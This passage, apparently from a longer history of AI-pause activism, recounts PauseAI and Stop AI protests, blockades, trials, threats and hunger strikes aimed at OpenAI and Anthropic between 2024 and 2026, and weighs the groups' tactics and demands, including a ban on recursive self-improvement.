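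By then Altman had admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and was renegotiating it (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Under the new terms, the Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies, such as phone locations. The National Security Agency and other defence intelligence bodies cannot use the service unless the parties modify the contract. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new terms a significant improvement regarding surveillance but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

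Elmore was right about the direction of OpenAI's military work. Two years after OpenAI described this work as cybersecurity and suicide prevention, the company was supplying models for classified systems, and an outside lawyer could find nothing in the new terms about autonomous weapons. The early projects may not have led to the later ones, since OpenAI had other reasons to want the government as a customer, but people had good reason to worry in 2024 about where the work was going.

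None of this makes the 2024 announcement more accurate. Its readers needed to know what OpenAI was doing at the time, and those who pictured weapons were wrong. The 2026 agreement also fits Samin's view of the usage policy, because the limits that mattered were those negotiated in the contract. In January 2024 he had suggested different wording to Elmore: OpenAI described the work as cybersecurity, nobody outside knew whether it included weapons, and the company's governance would not prevent weapons work. That version would have been accurate and would have made her argument about the future better than her own text did.

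### The protest of 13 May

PauseAI's next protest at OpenAI was part of an international day of protest on Monday 13 May 2024, about a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul. About a dozen people came to the San Francisco headquarters that morning, according to KQED, the local public broadcaster. That was fewer than in February, and fewer than the 30 to 40 a participant had counted in October 2023.

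The protesters' signs included "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". Liron Shapira, a spokesman for PauseAI, told KQED that AI companies were only a few steps from building systems more intelligent than humanity, which nobody knew how to control. He hoped regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

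On the same day, OpenAI presented a new version of its model in a livestream. The new version answered faster, worked with sound and video, and could read a person's mood from their face. PauseAI had chosen the date because of the summit, so the overlap was probably luck, but it helped a protest of a dozen people get attention. KQED put the new model and the protest in one headline.

The protests elsewhere were also small. Gordon's TIME article, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024), reported protests in thirteen countries, with about 20 people in London. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in fourteen cities, including New York. The two counts are consistent if the United States was the only country with protests in two cities.

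In an early draft of its announcement, PauseAI (2024) repeated the demands of October 2023 almost word for word, including the mild request that companies support a pause in principle. Most of the new material was statistics. More than 70% of people surveyed wanted to slow AI down, and over 60% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI. PauseAI also called human extinction "likely", citing average estimates of its probability that ranged from 9% to 40%. Those figures are alarming, but even the highest is below one half, so they don't show that extinction is likely.

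The protesters gave different reasons for being there. In London, Gordon heard Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, say in a speech that AI companies could not be trusted because of how they treated their workers and took other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost income since ChatGPT appeared, but said she came mainly because of the greater dangers ahead. Another protester, Anthony Bailey, feared that the most profitable systems would also be the easiest to lose control of. All of these concerns can bring supporters to the movement, but not all of them are arguments for a pause. Better pay for writers, for example, would address part of Steele's complaint without reducing the risk of losing control that worried Bailey.

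Unlike the rest of the campaign, the San Francisco signs were aimed at individual engineers. Shapira and Joep Meindertsma were speaking to governments, and Meindertsma called for an international treaty and said that only the people in the room in Seoul had the power to stop the race. By telling engineers "Quit your job", PauseAI asked far more of them than of their employer, and the engineers most likely to listen were those who already worried about safety. If only they left, OpenAI would carry on with a less cautious staff. Shulman raised a similar objection to a pause by the most careful companies alone. The slogan makes more sense as an appeal to conscience, or as a way to make the work less respectable, than as a plan for stopping OpenAI.

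### What the Seoul summit produced

The summit took place on 21 and 22 May, with an online session for national leaders and a meeting of ministers in Seoul. PauseAI had feared that it would be a disappointment, because fewer governments and companies planned to attend than had gone to Bletchley Park. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms that attendance was down but describes this as normal for an event billed as a "mini summit".

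In their paper on the Seoul summit, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote that the most important result was the spread of AI safety institutes, government bodies that build the state's own expertise on advanced AI. Britain and the United States already had one, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had now announced theirs. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link these institutes in a network. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, also made voluntary safety commitments to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below that level.

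On paper, that last promise commits the companies to stop under certain conditions, which is closer to PauseAI's demands than anything the governments signed. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it, so the summit produced neither the precedent Shapira wanted nor the treaty Meindertsma wanted. The institutes could still give governments some of the expertise needed to enforce a treaty. But safety was already becoming less central to the summits. The hosts in Seoul had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at the next summit, in France in 2025.

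## The break with Stop AI and the protests at Anthropic

Sam Kirchner's group No AGI had joined PauseAI US at OpenAI in February 2024. Later that year, he and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI. Both men had been involved in PauseAI and had wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the exit, but Elmore would not allow it. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

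PauseAI US holds its own protests to stricter rules than the law requires. It consults the authorities and the building's security staff when planning them. It does not allow signs that show blood or could be read as a threat, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement.

The two groups also have different aims. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI. Kirchner argued that nobody can prove something smarter than people will stay safe forever, and if he is right, a pause that lasts until somebody proves it would never end. PauseAI already accepts that its pause might be permanent, so in practice the groups mainly disagree about methods.

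### Stop AI's case for breaking the law

Stop AI's members think there is very little time left. Before a court hearing in November 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, said she and her fellow defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. She asked what other people would do if they believed that, KQED reported. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent direct action against an imminent threat to people's lives. On this view, trespassing is a much smaller wrong than the one it is meant to prevent.

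By Reichstadter's account, the group blocked OpenAI's doors from October 2024 to February 2025. On 22 February 2025 he locked the front doors with a steel chain through the handles and sat down in front of them with Kaufmyn and others. OpenAI called the police. According to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chains.

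It was a Saturday, and the offices were closed. This weakens the argument from necessity, because locking an empty building does not delay AI research and so does not prevent the harm. Reichstadter's other argument was that the blockades had attracted attention around the world. The blockades also led to a criminal case, in which the defence served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The defendants admitted blocking OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial because, as Stop AI put it, a jury of ordinary people would for the first time have to consider the threat of extinction from AI.

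Publicity is a more plausible justification for the blockades than necessity, but legal protests attract publicity too. The blockades would have to attract enough extra attention to make up for the people they put off, and Stop AI has offered no evidence of this beyond the news coverage.

In 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, with sentencing scheduled for 22 June. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. The jurors had to decide whether Kaufmyn broke the law, so their verdict is weak evidence of what they thought of AI.

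### The lockdown at OpenAI

By the time of the verdict, Stop AI had lost both of its founders. In November 2025 Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's money, according to Stop AI's public statement. He renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people who work at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police about its concerns. When members met him later on the day of the assault, he accepted responsibility, and they did not think he was an immediate threat. On the morning of Friday 21 November they found his West Oakland home unlocked and him gone.

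Shortly before 11 a.m. that day, police received a call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left the building. Nobody attacked the offices. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Both groups condemned the threat. PauseAI US said that it categorically rejected violence and threats of violence, and that Stop AI was a completely separate organisation. Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms", but ended its statement with a message to him that included "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the message very inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that he might hurt them.

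Stop AI says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025. That December, police arrested him again outside OpenAI, where he was allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away.

### The attack on Altman's home and the charge of radicalisation

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had belonged to the global PauseAI Discord server for two years and posted 34 messages there. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence.

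He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he received a firm "yes" and stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore, who was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, felt that people were smearing her organisation. She pointed out that PauseAI US organises through its own channels, not the global server, and that the suspect had never held an official role.

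Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, holds the groups partly responsible. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicalised without anyone calling for violence. She sees the November lockdown as a warning sign.

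Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want regulation or a pause. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and saw more danger in ignoring them. His example was the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to new machines.

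Lubrano's distinction answers the claim that these groups want violence, but Weiss-Blatt was talking about what listeners do. Her worry is reasonable, because people who believe they have three years to live may answer Kaufmyn's question differently from Kaufmyn. But two cases can't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many people heard the same warnings and did nothing or went to a legal march. Staying silent would do harm too if the danger is real. Her charge would also apply to the companies, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

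Protest groups control how they treat people who start to talk about violence. Stop AI seems to have handled this fairly well, since it warned the suspect off and reported its own founder to the police. PauseAI US vets its volunteers, but vetting could not have stopped a stranger from posting on another organisation's public server. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

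### The argument about Anthropic

Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company says it does safety research alongside developing its products. Many effective altruists work there or have friends who do. Elmore thinks Anthropic's reputation for safety makes it more harmful, because it makes building frontier models look respectable and attracts people who might otherwise oppose it. She has told effective altruists that those who see Anthropic as their friend are repeating the mistake many of them made about OpenAI. She thinks people who take jobs at AI companies to influence them from within are deluding themselves. She refuses to be friends with anyone who works for one, or to go to parties where she would have to be nice to them while they feel included in safety work.

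An effective altruist who had given PauseAI $30,000 thought it unfair of Elmore to write off the whole movement. Another cited a survey of the Effective Altruism Forum's users, in which only 5% wanted to speed up AI, while 26% wanted some form of pause now and 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI. The survey shows that most users do not share the companies' aims. It doesn't address Elmore's main complaint, which is about people who think AI could well kill everyone but stay on friendly terms with those who build it.

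Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models is that others will build them anyway. Some employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, according to a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun quoted in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026). In Sun's summary, his strategy is that Anthropic must keep winning to keep the world safe.

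Raemon (2026), a critic, describes the plan more fully in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*. Raemon understood from conversations with employees that Anthropic wants to build the most powerful AI that it can still make safe, then use that AI to improve the world's position. In the meantime, being a leading company would give it a say in the rules. Raemon did not rule out that this could work, and thought Amodei had real convictions. Anthropic's refusal to give up its limits in the dispute with the Pentagon supports that view of Amodei, but those limits were about how customers use its models, and the protesters object to the company building more powerful ones at all.

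Raemon objected that Anthropic greatly overestimates its ability to stop at the right point. Start-up founders are usually too optimistic about their plans, which does little harm when the worst outcome is a failed company. Raemon also suspected that Anthropic speeds up the race, because OpenAI would be less keen on using AI to improve AI if Anthropic were not doing it. If true, this undermines Anthropic's main reason for taking part, but the claim is hard to check because nobody can observe how OpenAI would behave without Anthropic.

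Protesters also complain about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more powerful models safely. They say Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it changed the policy in February 2026. In its investor prospectus that autumn, Anthropic said it was considering further updates to keep humans in control of frontier development. Elmore had asked OpenAI in 2024 what a company's policies are worth if the company can rewrite them, a question that also applies to Anthropic.

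### The hunger strike of 2025

WIRED reported that Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI had demonstrated outside the San Francisco offices of several companies, including Anthropic, but did not say which groups had protested at which companies. PauseAI San Francisco may therefore have held its own protests at Anthropic, although other people organised the best-documented ones.

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street on 1 September 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI, to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and to have Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for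 a meeting.

Some people who worried about AI thought Reichstadter should have picked a more reckless company. One defender of his choice replied that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company than he would at OpenAI. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, and would look inconsistent if he were responsible for any action against the strike. Reichstadter hoped to find "10 people of integrity at Anthropic", a reference to the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if it has ten righteous inhabitants.

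Two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not responded publicly. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. In London, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, had started a similar strike outside Google DeepMind, but he ended it after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. He had asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, and he made this the demand of his next campaign.

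### The marches for a conditional pause

Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, held its first large march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic, who then went to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. Reichstadter and members of Stop AI took part, and PauseAI members reportedly did too.

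On 11 July the campaign marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of the crowd ranged from over 100 to about 400. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes a photograph of a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters, though the slogan alone doesn't prove that the group brought it. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) puts the crowd in the "low hundreds" and describes a goofy, polite march with a band. Even the lowest estimate is more than double the 30 to 40 people a participant counted at PauseAI's San Francisco protest in October 2023.

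The marchers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major developer in the world credibly did the same. Sloan joined because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general.

PauseAI also believes that no company will stop alone, and concludes that governments must make them all stop. Under the conditional pause, a company promises to stop only if its rivals do too. It gives up nothing until they agree, so it cannot refuse on the ground that they would overtake it. However, a single developer, perhaps in China, could release all the others by refusing. Trazzi told Campbell that a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed, but the demand does not include an enforcer. PauseAI's treaty would create an agency to enforce a pause and would also cover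 companies that do not exist yet, but far more parties would have to agree to it. The two demands are compatible, and governments would probably find a treaty easier to negotiate if the companies had already promised to stop.

Anthropic has come fairly close to accepting the idea. In a post that Sloan quotes, the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The institute plans to help build systems that would let developers verify that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it expects that Anthropic would slow down or pause temporarily, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

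That is an expectation, not the public promise the marchers wanted from Amodei. It also depends on verification that does not exist yet. The condition is reasonable, because a company that cheated during a pause could gain a decisive lead, but it allows Anthropic to continue until verification exists.

### The day Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering ever. At 11 a.m. that day, protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around 100, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) put it at over 100. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with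 our lives".

The rally's web page, Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, names no organising group and does not mention PauseAI. A separate protest outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York had different organisers. Hendrix (2026), in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, lists mostly climate and left-wing groups, such as Climate Defiance and the city's chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America.

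The San Francisco organisers took much of their case from Anthropic's prospectus. On page 7 the company told investors that each version of its model Claude helps build the next, and called this one of its most significant advantages. On page 32 it disclosed concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that these risks will grow as AI takes over more of AI research. The organisers suggested that protesters bring signs saying "PAGE 32".

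Their proposed rule would let companies keep using today's models for AI research but bar them from using any stronger model for it. They said a full, coordinated pause would be even better, and described the ban as an easier first step that would stop progress from accelerating without slowing it down. Companies could still train and sell stronger models, which PauseAI would forbid. The rule also looks harder to enforce than PauseAI's. Inspectors can track chips and large training runs, but to enforce a ban on RSI they would have to know how a company's staff use a model it already has.

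Carl Shulman had expected the political will for a pause to be much greater by about the stage at which the rally took place. The turnout of a hundred people in the rain is weak evidence that it was, though the organisers had planned the protest only a couple of days in advance.

By the afternoon most of the crowd had left. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that the police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, at about 2:30 p.m. for blocking the front doors. The police planned to give them tickets and court dates and let them go. Members of Stop AI stayed with their signs after the arrests.

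Tadepalli, who was at the rally, thought it had been far too friendly to Anthropic. Some signs made jokes that only AI researchers would understand, and one read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker who shouted "shut it down!" took the microphone again to explain that this meant only RSI. Tadepalli worried that reporters would see the protest as a dispute among insiders. In 2022 Tadepalli had helped to organise a strike of graduate students at the University of California. The strikers did not soften their message, although many liked their professors, and the professors Tadepalli spoke to understood that it was not personal.

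This is a milder version of Elmore's complaint about friendships with people at AI companies. Elmore broke off those friendships, while Tadepalli thinks protesters can keep them and still speak plainly. The comparison with the strike is imperfect because the students were not asking their professors to give up their work, whereas Raemon was asking Anthropic's employees for something close to that. Raemon wrote that the employees would need a very strong reason to go on doing their normal jobs when they could spend all their time arguing with their leaders or lobbying politicians for laws to stop RSI.

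Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old protester, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. Davis reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026) that Callender wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), stop training and developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He also wanted all its products to carry a warning titled "AI might kill everyone". Anthropic did not immediately comment.

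*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. PauseAI would reply that drastic measures frighten away the public it needs, but a hunger strike is legal and endangers only the person fasting. Callender's strike has a different problem because it asked Anthropic to give up its business. Reichstadter had asked only for a meeting, which would have taken an hour of Amodei's time. Callender's strike entered its tenth day on 2 December.
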